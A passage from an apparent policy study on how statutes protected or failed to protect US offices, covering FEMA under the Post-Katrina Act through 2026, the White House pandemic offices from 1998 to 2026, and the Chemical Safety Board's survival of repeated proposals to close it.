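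Comparing disasters gives a rough check on these explanations. FEMA failed after Hurricane Andrew, when it was independent, and coped reasonably well with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, after it had joined the department. But Florida had a strong emergency agency of its own, and none of those storms flooded a major city. The Coast Guard also moved into the department in 2003, yet it rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina, and investigators singled it out for praise. The Homeland Security Act had kept the Coast Guard intact, with its own missions and commanders, while the department had divided FEMA's work among several offices. This evidence suggests that the merger made a poor response to Katrina worse, mainly by separating FEMA from preparedness and from its state partners. The merger probably mattered less than the storm, the flood walls and the decisions of individual officials.

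### The case for staying inside

By July 2006 members of Congress had introduced 15 bills to reorganise emergency management. Hogue and Bea counted eight that would have made FEMA independent again and seven that would have repaired it within the department. Congress kept FEMA in the department.

There were good arguments for that choice. A terrorist attack is also a disaster, and officials may not know for hours whether an explosion was deliberate, so separate departments for attacks and accidents would have to coordinate during the emergency. Inside the department, FEMA could draw more easily on the Coast Guard's boats and on thousands of other federal employees. Removing it would also have meant another reorganization only three years after the last. The Senate committee wanted to abolish FEMA because it considered the name discredited, but it proposed a stronger successor in the same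 department, with autonomy like the Coast Guard's. In 2009, *FEMA: In or Out?*, a report by the department's inspector general, also advised against removing FEMA from the department.

Supporters of independence could reply that the department's leaders would always care more about terrorism and borders, and that cabinet rank had worked well for FEMA in the 1990s. Both sides could point to cases, but there were few of them, and the directors differed too much to separate the effect of structure from that of leadership. Congress tried to get most of the benefits of independence while keeping FEMA in the department.

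### The Post-Katrina Act, clause by clause

President Bush signed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act on 4 October 2006, as part of the department's annual spending law. Most of its changes to FEMA's structure took effect on 31 March 2007.

The Act made FEMA a "distinct entity" within the department, a status the Coast Guard and Secret Service already had. It also exempted FEMA from the secretary's general power to reorganise the department, so a secretary who wanted to repeat Chertoff's 2005 changes would now need an act of Congress.

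Another clause limits changes to FEMA short of a formal reorganisation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary may not substantially or significantly reduce FEMA's authorities, responsibilities or functions, or its capability to perform them. The Act also bars most transfers of FEMA's assets and missions to other parts of the department. The word "capability" matters because a secretary could otherwise keep every function on paper while removing the staff who carry it out. But a court would have to decide how large a cut counts as "substantial" or "significant".

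The Act requires the president to choose an administrator with demonstrated ability in and knowledge of emergency management and homeland security, and at least five years of executive leadership and management experience. Congress was plainly thinking of Brown. When Bush signed the law, he objected in a statement that this clause excluded many well-qualified people, and said he would interpret it in line with his constitutional power of appointment. Even so, the next four administrators the Senate confirmed, from 2009 to 2021, had all run emergency management for a state or for New York City.

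The administrator regained some access to the president, though less than Witt had. The administrator still reports to the secretary but is, by law, the principal adviser on emergency management to the secretary and the president. The president may also bring the administrator into the cabinet during a disaster, and the administrator may make recommendations directly to Congress after informing the secretary. None of these provisions protects an administrator from dismissal for unwelcome advice.

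Finally, the Act returned preparedness to FEMA by transferring most of the Preparedness Directorate, including the grants for first responders. It excluded four units, among them the offices for infrastructure protection and cybersecurity. The Act also required FEMA to lead the country's efforts against all hazards and added 13 responsibilities to those in the 2002 law. FEMA remained part of the department, but it had recovered most of the work it had lost.

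### Acting heads and the qualification rule

The hardest test of these clauses came after January 2025. Four days into his second term, President Trump suggested "getting rid of" FEMA. Kristi Noem, his Secretary of Homeland Security, promised to eliminate it. Trump did not send the Senate a nominee for administrator until May 2026.

The qualification rule applies to the administrator the president appoints. It does not clearly cover a temporary head, and the Vacancies Act does not require one to have the same experience. In January 2025, Trump gave the job to Cameron Hamilton, a former Navy SEAL. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Hamilton Sworn In as FEMA Administrator* gives his title at the time as "senior official performing the duties" of the administrator. Officials with such titles often act under delegated powers, which may not be subject to the Vacancies Act's time limits.

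The clause on advice to Congress gave Hamilton little protection during his first spell in charge. He wrote a memo titled "Abolishing FEMA" in March 2025, but in May he told a House panel that eliminating the agency would not be in the public interest. He lost his job the next day. His replacement, David Richardson, a former Marine officer from the department's office on weapons of mass destruction, tried to shrink the agency drastically. The Act's 300-day limit would have run out in mid-November 2025, when the Senate still had no nominee to consider. By March 2026 Karen Evans was the agency's acting leader.

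Trump then nominated Hamilton for the permanent post. Hamilton had worked on emergency planning at the State Department and on emergency medical services at the Department of Homeland Security, but had never been a state or local emergency manager. A generous reading of the rule's first part might cover him. Yet no senator questioned his suitability at the hearing in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's pick to lead FEMA pledges to be 'fair and reasonable'* (2026). The Senate confirmed him by 51 to 47 on 7 August, in a single vote on 74 nominees.

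FEMA had gone more than 18 months without a confirmed head. The clause therefore failed to ensure, as Congress had intended, that an experienced emergency manager would be in charge when a disaster struck. It may have influenced the choice of a permanent nominee, but the Senate, which was best placed to enforce it, did not insist on it. Hamilton did have support within the profession. Pete Gaynor, who had led FEMA during Trump's first term, praised his willingness to oppose the agency's elimination.

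### Staff, spending and the secretary's power

More than 4,300 employees left FEMA in fiscal 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. Another 2,500 had left in fiscal 2026 by May. These totals overstate the net loss because they include ordinary turnover and the agency later refilled some posts. FEMA still had more than 20,000 employees in August 2026, but the Government Accountability Office warned of a loss of experienced staff and institutional knowledge, which new recruits cannot quickly replace.

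In late 2025, senior officials at the department told FEMA's leaders to submit a plan that included a 50% staff cut. FEMA's supervisors objected. Unions had already sued over the administration's wider job cuts, and on 11 September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled in their favour on FEMA. She found that the 2006 law left staffing decisions to FEMA and barred the department from substantially reducing its functions. She wrote that the number in the plan looked "as if pulled from thin air". She also found a breach of the spending law that had ended a recent government shutdown (Kalmbacher 2026, *Trump admin 'unlawfully usurped the authority' of FEMA*).

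The ruling gave the limits on the secretary legal force, but by then the administration had dropped the 50% cut, and FEMA had begun rehiring after Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem in March 2026. Most of the employees who left had also gone before the ruling, many of them voluntarily. Illston ordered no specific remedy and told the two sides to discuss one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026).

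Noem had also required her office to approve any expense above $100,000. FEMA's status as a distinct entity did not prevent this rule, which left the agency's functions and legal status untouched but delayed billions of dollars in aid. *'Batshit Insane'*, an article in the progressive outlet Common Dreams, which strongly opposes the administration's policy, says the spending restrictions delayed search-and-rescue teams for the Texas floods of July 2025 by more than 72 hours. Mullin withdrew the rule after replacing Noem as secretary.

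### The cancelled mitigation grants

In April 2025, while Hamilton was temporarily in charge, FEMA cancelled Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), its main grant programme for reducing disaster damage in advance. A spokesperson called it "wasteful and ineffective". The decision halted about $3.6 billion for projects such as levees, drainage and stronger buildings. The cancellation resembled the end of Project Impact in 2001, but BRIC was based on a law that Trump had signed in 2018.

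A group of mostly Democratic-led states sued in July 2025. In August, Judge Richard Stearns barred FEMA from spending the money on anything else, and on 11 December he ruled the termination unlawful. A FEMA spokesperson then said that the department had never terminated BRIC, although the agency had announced in April that it was ending the programme, as NJ Spotlight News' *Will NJ towns get disputed federal funds to prep for weather disasters?* (2025) noted. FEMA still did not release the money. Stearns issued another order in March 2026, and less than three weeks later FEMA invited applications for $1 billion, as CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* reported.

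A statute thus saved BRIC from the fate of Project Impact, but communities lost nearly a year, and some had to scale back or abandon their plans. The ruling was also narrow. Stearns noted that the states had not asked him to compel any particular grant, to stop FEMA from later replacing BRIC with another mitigation programme, or to prevent the secretary from asking Congress to abolish BRIC. FEMA reopened the programme with new rules that ended funding for mitigation planning.

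The president could also restrict mitigation without cancelling a programme. States usually ask for extra mitigation money when they request a major disaster declaration, and the president decides whether to grant it. As of March 2026, Trump had not approved such a request for a year. The Post-Katrina Act restrains the secretary and was never meant to govern these presidential decisions.

### From abolition to a smaller mission

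Trump created a FEMA Review Council in January 2025, co-chaired by Noem and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Several members and most of the public comments favoured an independent FEMA. Noem opposed this and won, according to CNN's *Trump's FEMA council to recommend dramatic downsizing and overhaul* (2025). The December draft would have kept the agency in the department, changed its name and halved its workforce. The final report, approved in May 2026 after Noem had left, recommended a review of staffing needs instead of the 50% cut.

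The council still wanted to close "the chapter on FEMA" and hand more of FEMA's work to the states. It proposed an increase of more than 50% in the damage threshold that helps determine whether a state qualifies for federal aid. It estimated that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the new threshold. WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) quotes Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, a pro-market think tank, who argued that raising the threshold would save federal money and encourage states to prepare. Many state emergency officials said they lacked the money and staff to take over. Several of the council's recommendations would need legislation.

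The main bill in Congress, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act, would instead take FEMA out of the department. It would also pay states faster, as the council wants, by replacing slow reimbursement with advance grants. Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who chairs the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, and Rick Larsen, its senior Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2025, and their committee approved it that September. Davidson (2026) reported in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* that it had still not reached the House floor by mid-July 2026, although the insurance industry had joined those urging Congress to pass it.

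Richardson has said that the administration abandoned the goal of eliminating FEMA (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). One likely reason is that only Congress can repeal FEMA's statutory duties, and senators of both parties defended its mission at Hamilton's hearing. Republicans also complained about the BRIC cancellation, and two-thirds of the counties that lost money had voted for Trump. OTA provided no comparable benefit to its critics' constituents.

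Since Hamilton's confirmation, the pressure on FEMA's mission has come from its own leadership. In late September 2026, he issued a memo on the agency's scope. *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission* (Gardner, 2026) describes the memo as "essentially redefining" emergency management. An internal memo to Hamilton dated 6 October proposed closing several offices that work on resilience, including those for strategy and analysis, according to UA.News' *Trump administration considers reducing FEMA centralization*, which relays reporting by The Hill. That October, Hamilton told state officials they should be able to begin recovery using their own reserves. FEMA had just published a report that described state emergency agencies as typically short of staff and money.

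The Post-Katrina Act is less useful against this kind of change. Its central protection forbids the *secretary* to weaken FEMA, and Illston's ruling protected FEMA's right to make its own staffing decisions. An administrator who decides to shrink the agency's mission is exercising that right. The administrator must still carry out the duties Congress assigned to FEMA, including mitigation and preparation for all hazards, so closing the resilience offices could bring another lawsuit. Richardson, who argues for much deeper cuts to FEMA in the opinion article *Last Chance*, doubts that the plan will get that far, because political appointees fear headlines blaming staff cuts for leaving FEMA unready for a major disaster.

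In December 2026 FEMA remains in the department, with a confirmed administrator, a reopened mitigation programme and fewer experienced staff than it had two years earlier. The 2006 Act still limits the secretary's power over FEMA, but Congress has neither made the agency independent nor approved the smaller role its leaders now want.

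## The White House pandemic offices, 1998 to 2026

For most of their history, the White House units responsible for pandemics lacked the founding law, thousands of staff and nationwide grants that FEMA has. They consisted of a few people on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and security policy for the president. Congress created the council in 1947, but the president and the national security adviser decide how to divide its staff into teams, known as directorates. Most team members are on loan from other agencies. A new national security adviser can therefore open, merge or close a directorate without asking Congress or dismissing anyone from government.

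George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump each closed or merged the health-security unit he inherited from the previous president. In 2022 Congress tried to end this pattern by establishing a pandemic office in law, but by mid-2025 the office had no staff.

### Opened, closed and reopened, 1998 to 2009

Kenneth Bernard, a physician, joined President Clinton's National Security Council staff in August 1998, according to a biography from the Defense Science Board (2023), a Pentagon advisory panel. He later led a new office for health and security. No outbreak in the United States seems to have prompted the office's creation. Officials in those years worried more about germ weapons, partly because a Japanese cult that had experimented with them released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bernard left in January 2001, when the Bush administration took office and eliminated his post.

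After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn, Bush's homeland security adviser, Tom Ridge, called Bernard back to reopen the office (Roll Call, *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies*, 2020). The new unit belonged to the Homeland Security Council, a sister body of the NSC, and TIME credits it with helping against SARS and avian influenza. At first it focused mainly on bioterrorism. Government Executive's *Kenneth W. Bernard* (2004) describes how he built up drug stockpiles, placed air monitors in cities to detect germs and toxins, and reviewed the country's entire biodefence for gaps.

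The incoming Obama administration closed the office in 2009 and divided its work among three NSC directorates, which dealt with domestic resilience, international development and nonproliferation. According to Roll Call, none of them focused primarily on health security. A new strain of swine flu reached the United States that spring and killed about 12,000 Americans within a year, by official estimates, but the administration did not restore a separate office.

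### Ebola and a new directorate

The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa changed Obama's view. According to Just Security's *Lessons Ignored*, a critical account of the later closure, several parts of the NSC staff each handled a piece of the early American response, and none had full information about it. Federal rules on screening travellers had gaps, and several governors imposed quarantines on medical workers returning from the region. Obama appointed Ron Klain, a lawyer and experienced White House official, to coordinate the response.

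Klain's team arranged for all travellers from the affected countries to arrive at one of five airports, where officials screened them and put them in touch with their local health departments for 21 days of monitoring. This required coordination among airlines and their regulator, border officers, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), governors and county health workers. None could give orders to the rest, so somebody close to the president had to decide who would do what.

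Beth Cameron, a civil servant, led the permanent team that followed, the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense. She says it began in 2016, although some accounts say 2014. In The Washington Post's *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (2020), she compares the team to a smoke alarm. Her staff followed outbreaks abroad, such as a yellow fever epidemic in Angola that threatened to use up the world's vaccine supply, and alerted senior officials when an outbreak began to look unusual. They also worked with more than 60 countries to measure and improve laboratories, disease reporting and emergency centres, drawing on $1 billion from Congress's Ebola spending. The team reported to a senior response coordinator, the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser.

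This directorate survived the change of president in January 2017. Cameron stayed until March to help with the handover, and Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer, who had run a large malaria programme under Bush and Obama, succeeded her. According to a Los Angeles Times report excerpted in KFF's *Trump Administration Faces COVID-19 Pandemic Without NSC Global Health Security Team*, the team was checking daily on H7N9, a bird flu that was spreading in China and killed a high proportion of the people it infected.

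### May 2018: closed or consolidated?

John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018. The next day Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser and one of the officials the pandemic team reported to, left the White House. In May, Bolton ended the directorate as a separate unit during a wider reorganisation of the NSC staff. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* records that some of its staff moved to a unit for weapons of mass destruction and others to one for international organisations. Ziemer left the administration, reportedly under pressure, and nobody with the same rank and responsibilities replaced him.

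Health experts protested the change, as did Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, who warned Trump that it could lead to American deaths. Most of the public heard about it only in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 13 March Cameron wrote that the White House had "dissolved the office" and left the country less prepared. Three days later Tim Morrison, who had run the merged team for a year, called the charge "specious".

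In *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office*, Morrison argues that the NSC staff had grown too big. It had roughly quadrupled since the Clinton years, to nearly 400 people, and members of Obama's administration agreed that it was too large. Bolton's reorganisation merged three overlapping directorates, for arms control, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health, into one for counterproliferation and biodefence. Morrison says he inherited a strong staff there, and that it produced a National Biodefense Strategy in 2018, an executive order on modernising flu vaccines, and a coordinated American response to Ebola in Congo. He adds that later staff cuts did not affect the biodefence team.

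The two former officials disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. Cameron acknowledged that biological experts remained in the White House, and Morrison acknowledged that Cameron's directorate no longer existed separately. Neither is neutral, since each was defending an office they had run. The directorate was absorbed into a unit with a broader purpose. It lost its name, its separate place in the organisation and its senior director, but much of its staff and some of its function continued there. Calling the directorate "closed" is accurate but could wrongly suggest that all the experts had gone.

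It is harder to tell whether the merger weakened the work. Morrison thought the combined team was stronger because specialists in related fields could share what they knew. That is plausible for bioterrorism but less so for an ordinary epidemic, where the main partners are hospitals and health departments rather than arms-control experts. Rank also matters, and CNN (2020) reported that an official with a similar brief after the merger had less authority than Ziemer. Just Security describes capable specialists who had little access to decision-makers. Morrison's account also leaves out the staff who moved to other units. Bolton said that global health had remained a top priority, but programmes against AIDS or for safer childbirth do little to prepare American hospitals for a new virus.

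Bolton's motive is uncertain. Even Cameron could not say whether he wanted to downgrade pandemics or simply to shrink the staff.

### What the merger did to the COVID-19 response

Some warnings came before the new virus, so criticism of the merger was not all hindsight. From January to August 2019, the health department ran a simulated influenza pandemic called Crimson Contagion, in which 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The department's draft findings, dated that October, showed that the federal government was underfunded, underprepared and uncoordinated, according to a New York Times report relayed in KFF Health News' *Government Pandemic Simulations Over Past Year Highlighted U.S. Vulnerabilities*. In November 2019, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged the White House to re-establish the directorate under a senior leader, in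 a passage reproduced in The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*.

The exercise fits Cameron's argument but cannot prove it, because nobody ran the same simulation while her directorate existed and the federal government had long underfunded preparedness. The think tank's advice shows that some informed people thought the merger had left a gap, but not how large it was.

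Cameron wrote that nobody could assess the full impact of the closure, but she thought it had clearly contributed to the slow response, because her old office would have pressed the agencies on testing, protective equipment and laboratory capacity. Testing is probably her best example. In February 2020 the CDC sent out test kits with a faulty component, while federal rules slowed other laboratories that wanted to make their own. A senior official whose only job was pandemics might have seen the problem sooner and pushed the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to solve it together. But that official could not have repaired the test, and the merged directorate could also have warned about the problem.

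The directorate also had no power over the president, who played down the virus in public for weeks. The Obama administration had left behind a pandemic "playbook", and Trump's officials were briefed on it in 2017. According to Just Security's *Timeline of the Coronavirus Pandemic and U.S. Response*, the administration reportedly did not adopt it, and an NSC official said in March 2020 that newer policies had replaced it. Officials who had served Bush and Obama told ABC News that the government had failed to use plans it already had. One of them, James Lawler, said in Good Morning America's *'They didn't run the plays'* that the pandemic had unfolded much like exercises held years earlier. If these officials are right, a lack of planning was not the main problem. A separate directorate would have been a better advocate for the plans, but the president could still have ignored it.

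The merger may well have slowed the government's response in January and February 2020, when early action mattered most. The length of any delay can't be reliably estimated, and there is no basis for attributing a particular number of deaths to the merger. Morrison's claim that the merger made the team stronger has no better support. He cites the Ebola outbreak in Congo, but it never spread to the United States and so did not test the coordination of American hospitals, laboratories and governors.

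Critics of the merger often also mention the end of PREDICT, a programme that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) started in 2009 to look for dangerous viruses in wild animals before they infected people. Over ten years it spent roughly $200 million, trained laboratory workers in dozens of countries and found around a thousand previously unknown viruses. Its fieldwork stopped in September 2019, months before COVID-19 appeared. USAID said that the programme had reached the end of its second five-year term and that a successor would follow, and in April 2020 it gave PREDICT a short emergency extension. Some virologists had doubted from the start that a catalogue of animal viruses could predict which one would cause a pandemic. PREDICT's end left a gap in surveillance, but it is weak evidence that anyone intended to dismantle pandemic defences, and it is unknown whether the programme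 would have detected the new coronavirus.

### Congress writes an office into law

On his first day in office in January 2021, President Biden ordered the directorate restored, as PolitiFact's *Biden restores White House office for global health security* reports, and Cameron returned to lead it. A later president could cancel his order, so Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act with support from both parties in December 2022, as part of the annual spending law. The Act created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) within the Executive Office of the President.

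The Act made the office's director the president's principal adviser on preparing for and responding to pandemics. It required the office to coordinate federal departments and report regularly to Congress on the country's readiness. An article in Think Global Health by one of the office's former leaders describes its tasks as also including closing gaps in disease surveillance and keeping the country ready between emergencies. The president can fill the director's post in a day because it does not require Senate confirmation, but the Vacancies Act sets no limit on how long the post may stay empty.

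OPPR opened in July 2023, seven months after the law passed. It took over from the White House's temporary teams for COVID-19 and mpox, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*. Its first director, Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired major general, started on 7 August. He had been running the restored NSC directorate, which continued alongside the new office.

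Accounts of OPPR's size differ. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, TIME counted 18 in January 2025, and the office's former leader writes that it had more than 20. Some of the difference may come from when each count was made and whether it included people on loan. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* puts the number of staff working on biological security across the White House at up to 30 by the end of Biden's term. OPPR cost about $2 million in 2024, and Biden asked Congress for $6.2 million to enlarge it the following year.

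Much of OPPR's work in 2024 concerned H5N1, a bird flu that had begun to infect dairy cattle and some of the people who handled them. The office brought together the agencies responsible for farms, food and human health, worked with states to test more milk, and oversaw payments for millions of extra doses of vaccine. It also surveyed federal spending on drugs, vaccines and tests to find out what the country lacked, and wrote a new playbook for outbreaks. These accounts come mostly from people who worked there or in the Biden administration, and there seems to be no independent evaluation of the office's work.

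### An office with nobody in it

Trump told TIME in April 2024, before the election, that the office was a "way of giving out pork" and that he would probably disband it, because the country had learned a lot and could mobilise when it needed to. The government's COVID-19 vaccine programme gives this argument some support, since it was set up after the pandemic began and produced results in less than a year. But mobilising takes time, and in 2014 and 2020 federal agencies were still working out who was in charge after the disease had begun to spread. A standing office costing $2 million a year would pay for itself if it shortened that delay even slightly in one serious epidemic.

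He could not repeal the Act alone, but he did not need to repeal it to empty the office. Of the 18 people at OPPR in January 2025, 14 were career officials on temporary assignment. Friedrichs and his deputy were political appointees who left with Biden, and several of the career officials went back to their own agencies. According to Think Global Health, the new administration inherited six people, all of whom had gone by the end of June. An administration can empty an office staffed this way simply by letting the assignments run out.

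In February 2025 several news organisations reported that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert and former head of the army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, to lead OPPR. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* reports that infectious-disease specialists were relieved by the news. NOTUS still describes Parker as OPPR's appointed head, but the office's former leader says that Parker never took that job and was instead the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. The former leader's account is more specific and probably right. If so, OPPR had no director from the inauguration onwards. Parker resigned in July 2025, which left the NSC's biosecurity directorate empty as well.

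OPPR still existed by statute, but it had no director, staff or visible output because the president had not filled its positions. OTA also existed only by statute, but in its case Congress had refused to fund it.

A White House spokesperson told NOTUS in 2026 that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions" in partnership with the agencies. A president needs some freedom to organise his own advisers, and most preparedness work happens in the health department and the CDC. An empty office alone does not prove that nobody in the White House was thinking about epidemics.

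However, the available evidence does not favour the White House's account. Dividing the work among several councils resembles the arrangement that Obama adopted in 2009 and abandoned after Ebola. The Atlantic Council cites a Washington Post report that at times after the cuts, no White House official worked solely on biosecurity. OPPR's playbook went to the NSC, but former officials could not say whether anyone was following it.

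A delayed policy on risky laboratory research offers a more concrete test. In 2025 Trump ordered a halt to "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, and gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days to issue new guidelines. More than a year later, it had not published them. A former official blamed constant turnover among the responsible staff at the NSC and the science office. The delay may have other causes, since scientists have argued for years over which experiments such rules should cover. But lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, because the president had asked for the policy himself.

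### A director on loan

By the summer of 2026, the administration faced record numbers of measles cases, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, a parasite in lettuce that had made thousands ill, and an Ebola epidemic in Congo that was on course to become the largest ever recorded. In early July it sent Sara Brenner, a physician and former deputy head of the FDA, to lead OPPR on loan from the health department. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director for bioresponse.

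Former health officials told NOTUS that both women were experienced and well placed to improve policy, but two people could not do the work of a full staff. One said nobody could run OPPR "as an army of one". The spokesperson said Brenner was there to help with "the multiple ongoing outbreaks". Congress wanted the office to prepare for outbreaks before they started, and one person busy with several current ones would have had little time for that.

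KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as OPPR's director on 10 November 2026, and showed the separate post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant. On 30 November the administration made her acting head of the FDA. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* and CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* report the move without mentioning OPPR, so it is unclear whether she kept the pandemic job or who would take it over. Even if she formally holds both posts, running the FDA would leave her little time for OPPR.

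Nobody seems to have sued to make the president staff the office. The closest thing to enforcement is an investigation by American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group that has often challenged the Trump administration. On 16 July it filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act for the government's pandemic plans, records of meetings OPPR had convened, and Brenner's messages about emerging diseases. The statute may have helped a little by making OPPR separate from the NSC. A federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the NSC is not subject to the information law, so the same requests to the old directorate would have failed. OPPR could still argue that it is exempt because it only advises the president.

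The lack of a lawsuit is unsurprising because nobody loses a grant when a coordinating office is empty, whereas the states that sued over FEMA's mitigation grants could point to money they had lost. Congress has a more obvious interest in seeing its law carried out, but Trump's party controlled both houses in 2025 and 2026. Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027 and could use its committees to ask why the office has so few people.

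### Outbreaks, elections and quiet years

| Year | Change | President | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Health adviser joins the NSC staff | Clinton | Growing worry about germ weapons |
| 2001 | Post eliminated | Bush | New administration |
| After the 2001 attacks | Biodefence office opens | Bush | September 11 and the anthrax letters |
| 2009 | Work split among three directorates | Obama | New administration |
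| 2016 | New directorate | Obama | Ebola in West Africa |
| 2018 | Directorate merged | Trump | New national security adviser |
| 2021 | Directorate restored | Biden | COVID-19 and a new administration |
| 2023 | OPPR opens under the 2022 Act | Biden | COVID-19 |
| 2025 | OPPR and the NSC directorate empty | Trump | New administration |
| 2026 | OPPR receives a director on loan | Trump | Several outbreaks |

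Presidents opened most of these offices in response to outbreaks or attacks, though the first, in 1998, was an exception. The 2009 swine flu killed thousands of people in the United States without leading to a new office, while Ebola killed two and led to a new directorate. The difference may be that the Ebola response publicly embarrassed the White House. A president has a reason to reorganise his own staff when a crisis exposes confusion among them, but may not when existing agencies seem to be managing a deadlier one.

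The dates do not fit very well with the idea that presidents close these offices when disease is out of the news. Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in the same week of May 2018 that Ziemer left. OPPR lost its staff in 2025 while H5N1 was infecting American farm workers and measles was spreading in Texas. These outbreaks may have worried few voters, but if that is enough to call a period politically calm, almost any closure would count as happening in one.

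Changes of leadership fit the dates better. Three of the four closures came in the first months of a new administration, and the fourth came a month after a new national security adviser arrived. None of these units lasted more than about 16 months under the president who inherited it. New leaders tend to reorganise the staff they find, and the last president's small team is easy to remove when its members are due to leave anyway. All four closures followed a change of party in the White House, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a successor from the same party would have kept the unit.

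The 2017 handover is the most encouraging of the four. The civil servant running the directorate stayed for two months, briefed the new advisers and handed over to a respected successor, and the unit kept working for another year. By contrast, OPPR was established by statute, but it lost its director and deputy on inauguration day in 2025 and was empty within six months.

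## Two accident-investigation boards with different legal foundations

The Trump administration tried and failed in 2025 to close the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents under a 1990 law. That law gave the board more protection than the White House pandemic office got from its own founding statute, which did not keep it staffed that year. The administration needed only a memo to dismiss every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions under a presidential order. Both boards investigated what had gone wrong and recommended changes, and neither could fine anyone or write rules. They are unusually similar, which makes them useful for judging how much protection a statute provides, although they also differed in other ways.

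### An investigator without penalties

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026) traces the decision to lawmakers' belief that existing agencies were not investigating major chemical disasters properly. They modelled the board on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes. The president nominates five members, the Senate confirms them for fixed five-year terms, and the board belongs to no department. The Clinton administration at first wanted to leave the job to existing regulators, and the board did not open until 1998.

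Two of those regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), mainly determine whether a company broke a rule. The board looks for causes whether or not a rule covers them. After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the board's investigators blamed deferred maintenance, poor planning and poor communication between plant operators.

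A major case can occupy about 20 investigators for more than a year, former investigator Johnnie Banks said in Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. They examine the wreckage, interview workers, read company records and put their draft report through internal and outside review. In September 2026, the board explained an explosion that had done $95 million of damage at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania 15 months earlier. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (Hale, 2026) reports that valves opened by mistake had let flammable gas flow back into a furnace.

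By September 2025 the board had issued 1,025 recommendations, which companies are free to ignore. TribLive reports that companies tend to follow the board's guidance anyway, but some do not. Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* (2026) reports that a resin manufacturer in Ohio never gave a substantive answer to five recommendations that followed a fatal explosion in 2021. The board wrote to the manufacturer again in September 2026, nine days after the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the accident, and got no reply.

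The Chemical Safety Board is tiny by federal standards, with a budget of $14.4 million for fiscal 2025 and a full-time staff of 42, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). It opened six investigations that year. Catherine Sandoval, a board member until July 2025, says about eight chemical incidents are reported each month, so the board investigated roughly one in sixteen. It has also been slow. When its current leaders began to clear a backlog in 2022, some cases dated from 2016. They finished the last of these in December 2023 and now describe the board as one of the most productive agencies in government. That is their own assessment, but the board has issued 22 final reports in three years.

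### Six proposals to close it

President Trump proposed eliminating the board in every budget of his first term and in the first two budgets of his second. Congress refused the first five requests and had not decided on the sixth by mid-November 2026.

| Fiscal year | White House proposal | Congress appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Eliminate | $11 million |
| 2019 | Eliminate | $12 million |
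| 2020 | Eliminate | $12 million |
| 2021 | Eliminate | $12 million |
| 2022 | Keep | $13.4 million |
| 2023 to 2025 | Keep | $14.4 million a year |
| 2026 | Eliminate | $14 million |
| 2027 | Eliminate | Stopgap funding to 11 December 2026 |

The fiscal 2026 attempt to eliminate the board went furthest. The Spokesman-Review reported that the White House budget office wanted the board's funding "permanently canceled" by 30 September 2026. Agencies' requests normally follow the president's budget, so the board asked Congress for zero dollars. AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025) adds that the board was expected to start closing before fiscal 2025 ended, which would have left Congress voting on an agency already winding down.

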